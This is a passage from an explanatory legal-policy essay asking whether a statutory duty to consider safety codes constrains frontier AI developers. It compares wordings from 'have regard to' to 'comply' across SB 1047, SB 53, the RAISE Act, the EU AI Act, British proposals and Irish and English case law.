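# Can a legal duty merely to consider safety codes constrain frontier AI developers?

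## What a duty to consider requires and why lawmakers use it

A duty to consider legally requires a decision-maker to take something into account, but not to follow it. Legislatures have long placed such duties on ministers, councils and other public bodies, usually in the words "have regard to". In a typical British provision, headed *Power to issue guidance*, the Secretary of State may issue guidance to certain authorities, and each "must have regard to any such guidance". More recently, lawmakers have tried to place similar duties on companies that build artificial intelligence. Under SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, developers "shall consider" guidance from standards bodies, according to Zvi's summary in *Guide to SB 1047*.

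Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates such models, counts OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among them. A safety code is a document of recommended safety practices for these companies, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. A public body may issue or recognise such a code, or the industry may agree on one. A safety framework, by contrast, is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

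A duty to consider a safety code requires only procedural compliance, which means completing steps such as reading the code and recording a decision. Lawmakers presumably want substantive change, which means that the developer builds, tests, secures or releases something differently.

### Five wordings

Lawmakers who want developers to take notice of a code can choose from at least five wordings. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

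| Wording | What the company must do | What record it leaves | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider, or have regard to | Read the code and decide what weight, if any, to give it | Perhaps a line in the minutes | Ignoring the code |
| Have due regard to | Consider the code with a rigour that fits the decision | Usually a reasoned internal paper | Consideration too thin for the decision |
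| Comply or explain | Follow the code or publish reasons for departing from it | A public statement | Departing in silence |
| Follow unless there is good reason not to | Follow the code, or have a reason that would satisfy a court or regulator | The reason and the evidence for it | Departing for a poor reason |
| Comply | Do what the code recommends | Proof of having done it | Any departure |

An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose a code recommends that, before releasing a new model, a developer have an outside organisation test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer's head of safety reads the recommendation and rejects it because the test would delay the release. The company records that reason in a one-line internal note, publishes nothing about the choice, and releases the model. The recommendation is realistic. Under the EU code,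 as METR describes it, a developer should use independent external evaluators for each new frontier model unless the model is no riskier than earlier ones.

Under a plain duty to consider, this developer has broken no law. In *Cork County Council v Minister for Local Government and Planning & Ors*, a planning case in the Irish High Court, Humphreys (2021) explained that having regard to a document means looking at it and giving it whatever relevance and weight the decision-maker thinks it deserves: "No kind of compliance is required by a have-regard obligation, merely regard." Even a code full of "must" and "shall" need only be considered. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Judicial Guidance on the Term "Have Regard To"* concludes that a body which has considered a document has had regard to it, even if it then wrongly rejects the document. The developer would be in breach if nobody had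 opened the code, or if no evidence showed that anyone had.

If the duty is one of due regard, whether the company has met it depends on what its note says. Humphreys wrote that an intensifier such as "due" generally gives the document more weight and raises the standard of reasons a decision-maker must give for departing from it. A note with one line about delay and nothing about biological risk could well fall short. A note that weighed the delay against the chance that the company's own testers had missed something would probably suffice, even if the company then made the same choice. Judicial guidance reproduced by the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland leaves the authority to weigh competing factors, unless its assessment is unreasonable or irrational. A Court of Appeal judgment held by The National Archives records that British ministers must have due regard to a policy statement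 on environmental principles. They may still make policy that is hard to reconcile with it.

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the developer is in breach because it departed from the code and published no explanation. It might cure the breach with a short web page saying that it judged the delay too costly, unless lawmakers also set a standard for explanations. Lawmakers also have to write the duty to explain into the statute, because Humphreys held that a duty to have regard does not automatically bring a duty to give reasons, and pointed to a provision of Irish planning law in which parliament had added one.

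If the developer must follow the code unless it has good reason not to, it has probably broken the law, because delay is a poor reason for skipping a test of this kind. A better reason would be that a government laboratory had just run an equivalent test. Norman's *When is guidance 'statutory' and does it matter?* quotes an English ruling on social services, *Rixon*, which allowed councils to deviate from ministerial guidance for good reason "but without freedom to take a substantially different course". A court or regulator judges the developer's reasons under this kind of duty, whereas under comply or explain the developer largely judges its own.

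Under a duty to comply with a safety code, a developer breaks the law if it releases a model that does not meet the code, and its reasons for doing so affect at most the penalty.

### Judicial review, negligence and the burden of proof

The consequences of a breach for the developer depend on who can take it to court and what they have to show. Most of the law on "have regard to" comes from judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* describes it as a challenge to how a body made its decision, not to whether the conclusion was right. A challenger who wins may gain little, since the body may be able to make the same decision again lawfully. Frontier developers are also private companies, which are not ordinarily subject to judicial review. If a council had made the choice in the example, a resident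 could have asked a judge to look at the file, but nobody has an obvious equivalent against a company unless lawmakers provide one.

Private companies do face negligence claims, but only after harm has occurred. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care that results in injury or property damage. If an attacker used the released model to make a weapon, the victims could sue the developer, but they would have to show that a reasonable developer would have commissioned the outside test and that the test would have prevented their injuries. The code could help them even though the developer had no duty to follow it. Courts generally treat a failure to meet safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

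The burden of proof determines who must persuade the court, and therefore who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In most civil trials, the plaintiff (the party who sues) must show that the claim is "more likely than not" true, as Nolo's *Preponderance of the Evidence Definition* puts it. Similarly, in have-regard cases, Humphreys held that once a decision states that its maker had regard to a document, the challenger must prove otherwise with evidence. That is hard to prove when the decision was made in a meeting inside a company.

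### The argument that considering changes conduct

Anyone who expects a duty to consider to make models safer needs a chain of premises something like this:

1. The duty forces someone in the company to pay attention to the code.
2. Attention produces reasons for following or rejecting what the code recommends.
3. The company records those reasons.
4. Someone outside the company can check the record.
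5. A bad record has consequences.

The premise that a company needs a law to draw its attention to safety practices is more plausible for an ordinary company than for a frontier developer. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, observe that frontier developers employ many of the world's leading AI safety researchers and devised many of the existing safety practices. These researchers do not need a statute to learn about outside testing. The duty might still bring the question from them to the executive who approves the release, which would have some value. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from studies of companies that had to plan for risks or disclose them.

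Considering a safety code may produce reasons for a decision, but a manager who has already fixed the launch date can find reasons to justify it. Psychology experiments on people who know they must explain a choice offer evidence on whether this expectation improves the choice or only the explanation.

A plain duty to consider does not require a company to record anything. Whether a record exists depends on what lawmakers add to the duty, as shown in AI statutes and bills, and on what developers write down voluntarily, as shown in their publications. Developers also have a reason to write less down. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen negligence to cover more of the harm AI models do. But according to a summary of the article in The ALI Adviser, the threat of liability can be expected to discourage developers from investigating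 and disclosing poorly understood risks. If so, the premises about records and consequences are in tension, because the more a bad record could hurt a developer, the stronger its reason to keep none.

Judgments on public bodies show how closely courts examine a record of consideration once they have it. For a company, the first question is whether any regulator, court or member of the public has the power to demand that record. The evidence on consequences comes from the rules that give a code weight in court and from the liability, immunity and fines that legislatures attach to it.

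The duty can achieve something even if some of the premises fail. A developer open to persuasion could read the code, decide that outside testing is worthwhile and commission it, even with no record and no regulator. But a developer that has already decided against testing will change course only if all the premises hold. The closest evidence on whether they all hold comes from laws that legislatures switched between "consider" and "follow", because researchers can compare conduct before and after the wording changed.

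One objection to such a duty is that a company can meet it with paperwork alone. In the example, a one-line note satisfied the law and nobody outside the company tested the model. Humphreys recounts that Irish courts have let stand a decision made after only "limited and somewhat unsatisfactory consideration" of guidelines. Frontier developers also have more reason than most to comply superficially. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites legal scholar Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development gives them strong incentives to do so.

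Defenders of the duty can reply that strict rules also invite empty compliance. Schuett and colleagues themselves list box-ticking among the faults of specific rules, and give Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. The reply is partly right, but a developer that grudgingly obeys a rule on outside testing has still had an outsider test the model, whereas one that grudgingly considers a recommendation has only read it. Binding laws can also produce only paperwork. METR notes that the annual audits Illinois will require from 2028 check whether a developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. The objection shows that the duty permits empty compliance, but how often developers would comply that way is an empirical question.

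### Why lawmakers choose it for fast-changing technology

Some of the reasons lawmakers use a duty to consider have nothing to do with AI. The law journal article *Judicial Review and Guidance* explains that governments like non-binding guidance because it is less heavy-handed than legal rules and they can issue it swiftly, without exposing anyone to civil or criminal liability. A duty to consider gives such guidance some legal standing with little political difficulty.

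The reason particular to AI is that the technology changes quickly, and most of the argument comes from an older debate about rules and principles. A rule prescribes specific behaviour, such as driving no faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves the driver to work out what to do. Schuett and colleagues set out this choice early and carefully for frontier AI. A rule might require developers to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol, while a principle might require only that frontier systems be "safe and secure". Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and are hard to write well before officials know what good practice is. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they give the regulator more work, because it has to judge each company's approach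 case by case.

They recommended beginning mostly with principles and moving towards rules as best practice emerged. They assumed, among other things, that the risks were poorly understood, that many safety practices were still nascent, and that regulators could assess a company's practices better than they could prescribe them. If one of these assumptions failed, they wrote, heavier use of rules might be preferable. Later work has taken a similar view. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the United Kingdom, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured a "trust but verify" approach and stressed the need to update legal thresholds as the technology changes. For outside testing, though, the assumption that practices are nascent is weaker than it was. By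 METR's account, the EU code now recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release.

This literature does not make a case for the duty to consider. How specific a requirement is and how binding it is are separate matters, and Schuett and colleagues expressly leave the second out of their framework. They wanted lawmakers to require developers to follow principles under close supervision by regulators, who might have permanent desks in the developers' offices. Such a duty is vague but binding, whereas a duty to consider a detailed code is nearly the reverse, since the code is precise but developers are hardly bound to follow it.

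Rapid change gives lawmakers some reason to require only that developers consider a code. A developer can then drop a recommendation that has become useless or harmful without waiting for anyone to amend it. But developers could also do this under a duty to follow the code unless there is good reason not to, or under a comply-or-explain rule if they published their reasons. The need for flexibility therefore does not by itself explain why lawmakers would choose the weakest wording.

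A better explanation is that if every recommendation bound developers automatically, whoever writes the code would in effect be making law, and could change it whenever they revised the text. Humphreys objected to much the same prospect in planning, where councils would have faced "an ever-changing, ever-shifting kaleidoscope of possible requirements" from documents that nobody had formally made binding. The objection is stronger the faster a public body can update a safety code. A legislature can meet it by requiring a formal step before a recommendation becomes binding, which takes time, or by requiring developers only to consider the code.

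## What AI laws and bills tell developers to do with safety codes

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, at first required developers to implement all the relevant guidance, but its final version required them only to consider it. The frontier AI laws that followed in California and New York used neither verb for this duty, and the EU took a different approach. In Britain, most proposals of this kind have placed the duty to consider on regulators.

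### How "implement" became "consider" in SB 1047

Early drafts of SB 1047 required developers to follow "covered guidance". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), in the version of 20 March this included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division. It also included the safety practices of comparable developers, practices that experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognised, and the standards of standard-setting organisations. Before training a model above the bill's threshold, a developer had to implement all of this guidance unless it determined that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. It had to incorporate the same guidance in making that determination.

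This was an extreme version of a duty to comply. The developer had to implement documents by many different authors, which might conflict, and good reasons for departing from one were no defence. Amendments of 16 April, printed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), narrowed the definition to official guidance and the practices of comparable developers, but developers still had to implement whatever fell within it. Under that draft, if outside testing for biological risks had become best practice among leading developers, a rival that skipped it to save time would probably have broken the law.

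| Version of SB 1047 | The developer's duty | Guidance it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | "Implement all covered guidance" | NIST, the Frontier Model Division, comparable developers, academic and nonprofit experts, standards bodies |
| 16 April 2024 | "Implement all covered guidance" | NIST, the Frontier Model Division, comparable developers |
| Committee amendments, June 2024 | "shall consider applicable guidance" | The Frontier Model Division, NIST, other reputable standards bodies |
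| Final text | "shall consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" | The US AI Safety Institute, NIST, the state's Government Operations Agency, other reputable standards bodies |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced "implement" with "consider" in its June amendments, which its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) prints in full. The committee explained most of its changes but gave no reason for this one. It said the package would "clarify and strengthen the bill's provisions", but this change weakened the provision it touched. Other amendments were stricter. The committee made outside audits compulsory from 2028. It also replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a flat prohibition, because it thought the original wording might require only that a developer try its best. Overall, the amendments gave developers more freedom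 over method and less over the level of risk they could impose.

The most likely reason for the change is that the Frontier Model Division could otherwise have made binding rules simply by publishing guidance. Humphreys raised a similar objection in Irish planning law. Industry groups had also complained about the bill in general. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the committee that the bill contained "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements".

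AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has a copy of the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Under that text, in "fulfilling its obligations under this chapter", a developer "shall consider industry best practices ..." the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, the Government Operations Agency "and other reputable standard-setting organizations". A parallel clause covered companies that operate large computing clusters.

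This clause is worded as a bare duty to consider, the weakest of the five, but the rest of the bill would have given it more force than the same words have on their own. The clause sat in the section on developers' safety duties, and the bill required two checks on compliance with that whole section. An independent auditor had to assess the developer's steps to comply every year from 2026, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The auditor would therefore have had grounds to ask whether the developer had considered NIST's guidance, and a named executive would have vouched for the answer. However, the bill did not require the signed statement to explain how the developer had treated the guidance.

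The consequences of ignoring the guidance would have been modest. The Attorney General could have obtained a civil penalty only if a developer's breach of its safety duties caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, presumably one ordering the developer to consider the guidance.

The guidance might have mattered more under the bill's main duty, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. But the bill listed four factors for a court judging reasonable care, and none mentioned official guidance. The factors were the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. A court could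 have considered the guidance under the last factor, but the list referred more directly to rival companies' practices.

SB 1047's drafters made rules binding when they wanted to. The Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations with "binding auditing requirements" and, separately, yearly guidance, which could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the safety duties. Developers only had to consider the guidance, even where it spelled out what the bill required of them. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer, calls this guidance "voluntary" and says developers "should consider" it, although the bill used "shall".

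Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so its duty to consider was never tested in practice. He objected to the bill on other grounds. According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), he wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The veto is therefore no evidence that a duty to consider was too weak or too strong.

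### SB 53: publish an approach, then keep to it

Wiener's next bill became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

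The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and others include the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the security of unreleased models.

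SB 53 does not require developers to consider a safety code. Its duty to consider applies to the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, which "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety and security before passing on incident reports. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match industry best practice. They must, however, comply with the commitments in their own frameworks or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

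The law does not fit any single row of the earlier table because it treats outside standards differently from the developer's own framework. The developer must comply fully with its own framework, but for outside standards it must only describe publicly how it approaches them. This second duty is weaker than comply or explain, because the law does not presume that the developer will follow the standards and so does not require it to justify each departure.

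The developer in the earlier example skipped an outside test for biological weapons risk because the test would delay a release. If its published framework promised such a test before every major release, the developer broke the law, and avoiding a delay is no excuse. If the framework said only that the company uses outside testers where it judges them useful, it probably did nothing wrong. In both cases the public can see at least part of the decision, because a large developer that deploys a new model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Under a duty merely to consider safety codes, the same decision would stay in an internal note.

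Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework contains. It argues that nothing in the law stops a large company from publishing a policy that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The group accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments, but says a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. It also says the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes earlier amendments to the bill that would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, but the enacted text has no such requirement.

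The extreme case is weaker than the group suggests. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that a page saying the company does none of these things is not a framework. The law also penalises failure to publish a compliant document and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which the group doesn't mention.

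These points answer only part of the objection. A company can have protocols for assessing and managing risks and still do both badly. The 30 days start from the change, so a developer can drop a commitment first and explain later, and the law sets no standard for the explanation. Holding companies to their promises also doesn't help much when they decide what to promise. A developer that promises twenty days of outside testing risks a penalty if it does only fifteen, while one that promises "appropriate" testing risks very little. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague frameworks, although publicity and competition for customers may encourage more specific ones.

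One provision of SB 53 can make guidance fully binding. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to California's rules on reporting safety incidents. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. Meeting the document then counts as compliance with the state's reporting rules, and failing to meet it is a violation. The document binds only developers that choose it, and only after the office has designated it, a formal step that was missing from the early drafts of SB 1047. The legislature could have treated safety codes the same way but limited the mechanism to incident reports.

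### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter duty. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that passed the legislature in June 2025 required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Americans for Responsible Innovation presented that version as the better model because it would have given the public recourse against a company with poor safeguards.

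The final version is much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the rewrite repealed the December text and replaced it with a new article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, and sets lower fines than the original proposal.

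Wiley treats the two states' wording on safety codes as the same, and it nearly is. New York also requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers its incorporation of national and international standards and industry best practices. But California requires the framework to cover how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while the text published by the New York State Senate requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. A company that wrote only that it "takes account of relevant standards where appropriate" might satisfy California but would have more trouble in New York, where a regulator could fairly ask which standards and what the company did about them. No court has interpreted New York's wording, because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

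The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement it, including further reporting and publication requirements. This office could require developers to explain more fully how they use a particular code, which would bring New York closer to comply or explain. Only public authorities can enforce the act. Wiley reports that penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the act expressly gives private parties no right to sue. California also leaves penalties under its framework rules to the Attorney General, but SB 53 lets employees who work on critical safety risks sue a developer that retaliates against them for whistleblowing.

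Some New York legislators want to go further with *Senate Bill S10456*, which concerns "minimum standards" for large frontier developers' frameworks. Such standards would directly address the complaint about empty frameworks, but the bill is still listed as in committee.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

The federal government may try to override both state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a growing conflict between state and federal regulation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Displacing one takes an act of Congress, a valid federal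 regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable precautions, so a developer could not meet it merely by reading a code or publishing an approach to one.

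Neither state law appears to have been displaced by December 2026. After the November elections, Smith (2026) judged in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the results would not end the American patchwork of AI laws, though they could lead to a federal standard.

### The EU: follow the code or prove another way

Under the EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice matters but is not compulsory. Article 55 places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant to capture the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The code details how they might do so.

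Until a harmonised European standard is available, a provider may rely on the code to show that it meets those duties. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. Declining to sign the code breaks no law. Signing it does not bring a legal presumption of conformity, which the Act grants only for compliance with harmonised standards.

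Unlike a duty to consider, Article 55 sets requirements that still apply after a company rejects a recommendation. If the developer that skipped the outside test had not signed the code, it would still have to evaluate and mitigate the risk adequately, and convince the Commission that its own methods achieved this. In its 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their measures with the code's in a gap analysis, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. So even a developer that rejects the code has a practical reason to go through it measure by measure.

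Of the five wordings, "follow unless there is good reason not to" is the closest to the EU scheme, but under the EU scheme compliance depends on whether the developer's alternative is adequate, not on its reason for departing from the code. A developer that ignores the code because it dislikes the Commission can still comply if its alternative works, and a thoughtful reason does not excuse an inadequate alternative. This makes the EU scheme stronger than "comply or explain".

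The broad terms of Article 55 of the EU AI Act are a weakness, because a company and the Commission may disagree about what "adequate" means for a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. The code gives the Commission only a benchmark for that argument, and a company with more technical staff than its regulator may be able to defend a cheaper method. The Commission could not begin enforcing these duties until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how such disputes end.

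### British proposals

The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed a duty of due regard for regulators, not developers. It set out five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. At first, regulators would have no new legal duty to do so. After a trial period, and when parliamentary time allowed, the government expected to pass a law requiring them to have due regard to the principles.

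If Parliament had passed this duty, it would have affected frontier developers only indirectly. A regulator would have had to consider the principles and then decide whether to use its existing powers over a company. It could have considered them rigorously and still done nothing, and a developer that ignored them would not have breached the duty. The duty would have applied even less directly to frontier models than to most products, because British regulators mainly cover particular sectors and uses, such as medicines or broadcasting, and none was responsible for the training of general-purpose models.

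In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government left the due-regard duty for regulators under review. It kept the non-statutory approach because it valued the freedom to adapt while the technology was changing. But it accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding requirements.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would create an AI Authority that must have regard to a list of principles. One is that businesses which develop or use AI should test it thoroughly and transparently. This clause would require the Authority, not the businesses, to have regard to that principle.

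More recent British activity has moved towards companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has drawn attention to AI through an AI-agent clause of October 2026, and its provisions on codes of practice are relevant to how a code can count as evidence. In November 2026 the House of Commons report *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* called for a duty to prevent harm. Such a duty differs from a duty to consider because compliance depends on whether the company did enough to stop the harm. A record of having read the right documents would help only if the reading had led to adequate precautions. A code could still serve as a guide to what counts as enough.

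### No bare duty in the main frontier laws

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act, the two most important laws on frontier developers in force in December 2026, contains a duty merely to consider a safety code. Nor does the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. The clearest example of such a duty is the clause in SB 1047, which never became law. Illinois and several countries also have less prominent AI laws, and one of these might contain such a duty.

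Japan's 2025 law to promote AI imposes an even weaker duty than a duty to consider. Under the law, businesses that use AI are expected to make efforts in line with its basic principles and to cooperate with government measures, with no penalties if they don't. A company that never opens a safety code would breach a duty to consider it, but it is hard to say what would breach a duty to make efforts.

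Frontier developers have not worked under a duty merely to consider safety codes in California or the EU, so we cannot tell directly from their conduct there what such a duty would achieve. The longest record of duties to consider comes from court challenges to decisions by ministers, councils and other public bodies.

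## How courts judge public bodies that must consider guidance

Irish courts have required the least of public bodies under a duty to consider. English courts have required more, especially where a statute calls for "due regard", and in 2020 they faulted a police force for not investigating a risk that nobody had shown to exist.

### Ireland: reading and weighing the guidance

In 1999, local authorities in and around Dublin drew up planning guidelines to manage the region's rapid growth. The guidelines directed most development outside the city to a few "development centres", which in County Meath meant mainly the town of Navan. Councils had to have regard to the guidelines when making their development plans, but Meath's councillors zoned large areas for housing in dozens of small towns. Michael Smith, who chaired the heritage body An Taisce, and Tony McEvoy, a councillor from neighbouring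 Kildare, asked the High Court to overturn the Meath plan.

The High Court of Ireland's *Tony McEvoy and Michael Smith v Meath County Council* (2003), a ruling on costs that followed the main judgment of 2002, describes the minutes of more than 70 council meetings. Councillors had considered zoning applications at over 50 of them but had not decided any application against the background of the guidelines. According to The Irish Times' *Legal challenge to Meath county plan fails*, the minutes also strengthened a suggestion that most zoning decisions owed more to lobbying, by landowners and others, than to planning considerations. The judge, Quirke, wrote of his "concern (and indeed unease)".

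The council still won. Its officials had told councillors fully and repeatedly what the guidelines were and why they mattered. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's summary of the ruling, Quirke held that acting against the guidelines after considering them did not prove a failure to have regard to them. A council could depart from them if it acted in good faith and its reasons were consistent with sound planning for its area.

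The Irish Times' *Guidelines will not halt rezoning by mavericks* argued that the ruling had allowed councillors in County Laois to consider major rezoning in breach of regional guidelines, though they might have done so anyway. Although Meath won, Quirke ordered the council to pay half the challengers' costs, partly because disputes over facts that it could have conceded had prolonged the trial. The bill was estimated at €500,000, according to The Irish Times' *Council has to pay euro500,000 bill for planning challenge*.

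The guidelines used much firmer language in *Cork County Council v Minister for Local Government and Planning* (2021), the Irish High Court case in which Humphreys defined "have regard to". Cork's county council had changed its development plan to support a retail outlet centre, a €100 million project according to The Irish Times' *Cork council wins challenge to Minister's direction over planning*. The national planning regulator objected that ministerial guidelines "required" an updated retail strategy, agreed with the city council, before any such change. On the regulator's advice, the minister ordered the county council to cancel the change.

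Humphreys quashed the minister's order. The guidelines stated that councils "should" or "shall" do certain things, but the council only had to have regard to the minister's opinion that it should do them. A minister who wanted to bind councils could use a separate power in the same Act to issue specific planning policy requirements, which councils must follow.

The government had also argued that a council departing from guidelines must explain why. Humphreys replied that Irish ministers must have regard to a list of factors before they deport someone, and the Supreme Court had accepted a fairly formulaic statement as proof that a minister had done so. He refused to interpret "have regard to" more strictly for other bodies than for ministers. He held that once a body has looked at a document, a court will normally overturn the weight the body gave it only if that weight was unreasonable.

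Cork's council had explained its thinking in detail in its chief executive's report and a letter to the regulator, and would probably have met a stricter test. Meath is therefore the better guide to how little explanation is enough.

### Munjaz: departing only for cogent reasons

English judges set a higher standard in a case about Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital. Ashworth sometimes secluded violent patients, which meant confining them alone in a room to protect others. A government code of practice recommended that a doctor review each seclusion every four hours, or 42 times a week. Ashworth's own policy provided for only three medical reviews a week from the eighth day. Colonel Munjaz, a patient whom the hospital had once secluded for 18 days, challenged the policy.

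In the House of Lords case *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), Lord Bingham held that the code was guidance and not instruction, but "much more than mere advice". A hospital had to consider it with great care and could depart from it "only if it has cogent reasons for doing so" (the cogent reasons test). Courts should examine those reasons more closely the more important and sensitive the subject. Lord Hope added that a hospital must set out its reasons clearly, logically and convincingly.

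The Mental Health Act provisions that Lord Bingham quoted required the minister to prepare a code for the guidance of doctors and managers. They did not require hospitals to follow the code, or even to have regard to it. Lord Bingham still gave it great weight because the minister had to consult on it and lay it before Parliament, and because it protected detained patients who could not easily protect themselves.

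Ashworth won because it could explain why the code did not fit its patients. It had plainly studied the code, since its policy copied important parts and referred to others, and six of its doctors and managers gave evidence. Lord Bingham accepted three points:

- The code addressed mental hospitals in general and not the special problems of high-security ones.
- It did not allow for patients who needed seclusion for more than a few days. In Ashworth's experience their condition changed slowly, and staff could not safely trust an apparent improvement until it had lasted.
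- Parliament had left the final decision to the people responsible for treating the patients.

The mental health charity MIND and the official Mental Health Act Commission strongly disputed the hospital's evidence. Lord Bingham replied that courts should not settle debatable questions of professional practice. If a hospital had cogent reasons for its policy, the policy was lawful even if many eminent experts disagreed. It may have helped Ashworth that Munjaz did not claim the less frequent reviews had harmed him or lengthened his seclusion.

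The Court of Appeal had wanted a stricter rule, under which a hospital could depart from the code for an individual patient, or for a group with well-defined characteristics, but not as a general policy with an arbitrary cut-off such as seven days. Lord Bingham rejected this because it gave the code more weight than Parliament had and took judgment away from local managers. Lord Steyn, dissenting, agreed with the Court of Appeal and described the code as an attempt to set some modern standards and "the best we have at present". The stricter rule would let a developer justify skipping an outside test for one unusual model, but the rule that prevailed would also let it adopt a standing policy of doing without such tests if its reasons were good enough.

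### Due regard under equality law

Under British equality law, public bodies must have due regard to certain needs, such as the need to eliminate discrimination. The current version of this duty is the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. Much of its case law goes back to *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008). A retired, disabled woman without a car brought the case when her rural post office faced closure. She also objected to ministers removing Royal Mail from a list of bodies with extra duties towards disabled people.

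The judges, sitting at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, drew six principles from earlier cases:

1. The people who take the decision must know about the duty.
2. They must fulfil it before and while they decide. Justifying the decision afterwards is not enough.
3. They must exercise it "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind", and not by ticking boxes.
4. The body remains responsible for the duty. A contractor can carry out practical steps, but only under proper supervision.
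5. The duty is a continuing one.
6. The body should keep adequate records. This is good practice and not a strict requirement, but a body without records may find it harder to persuade a court.

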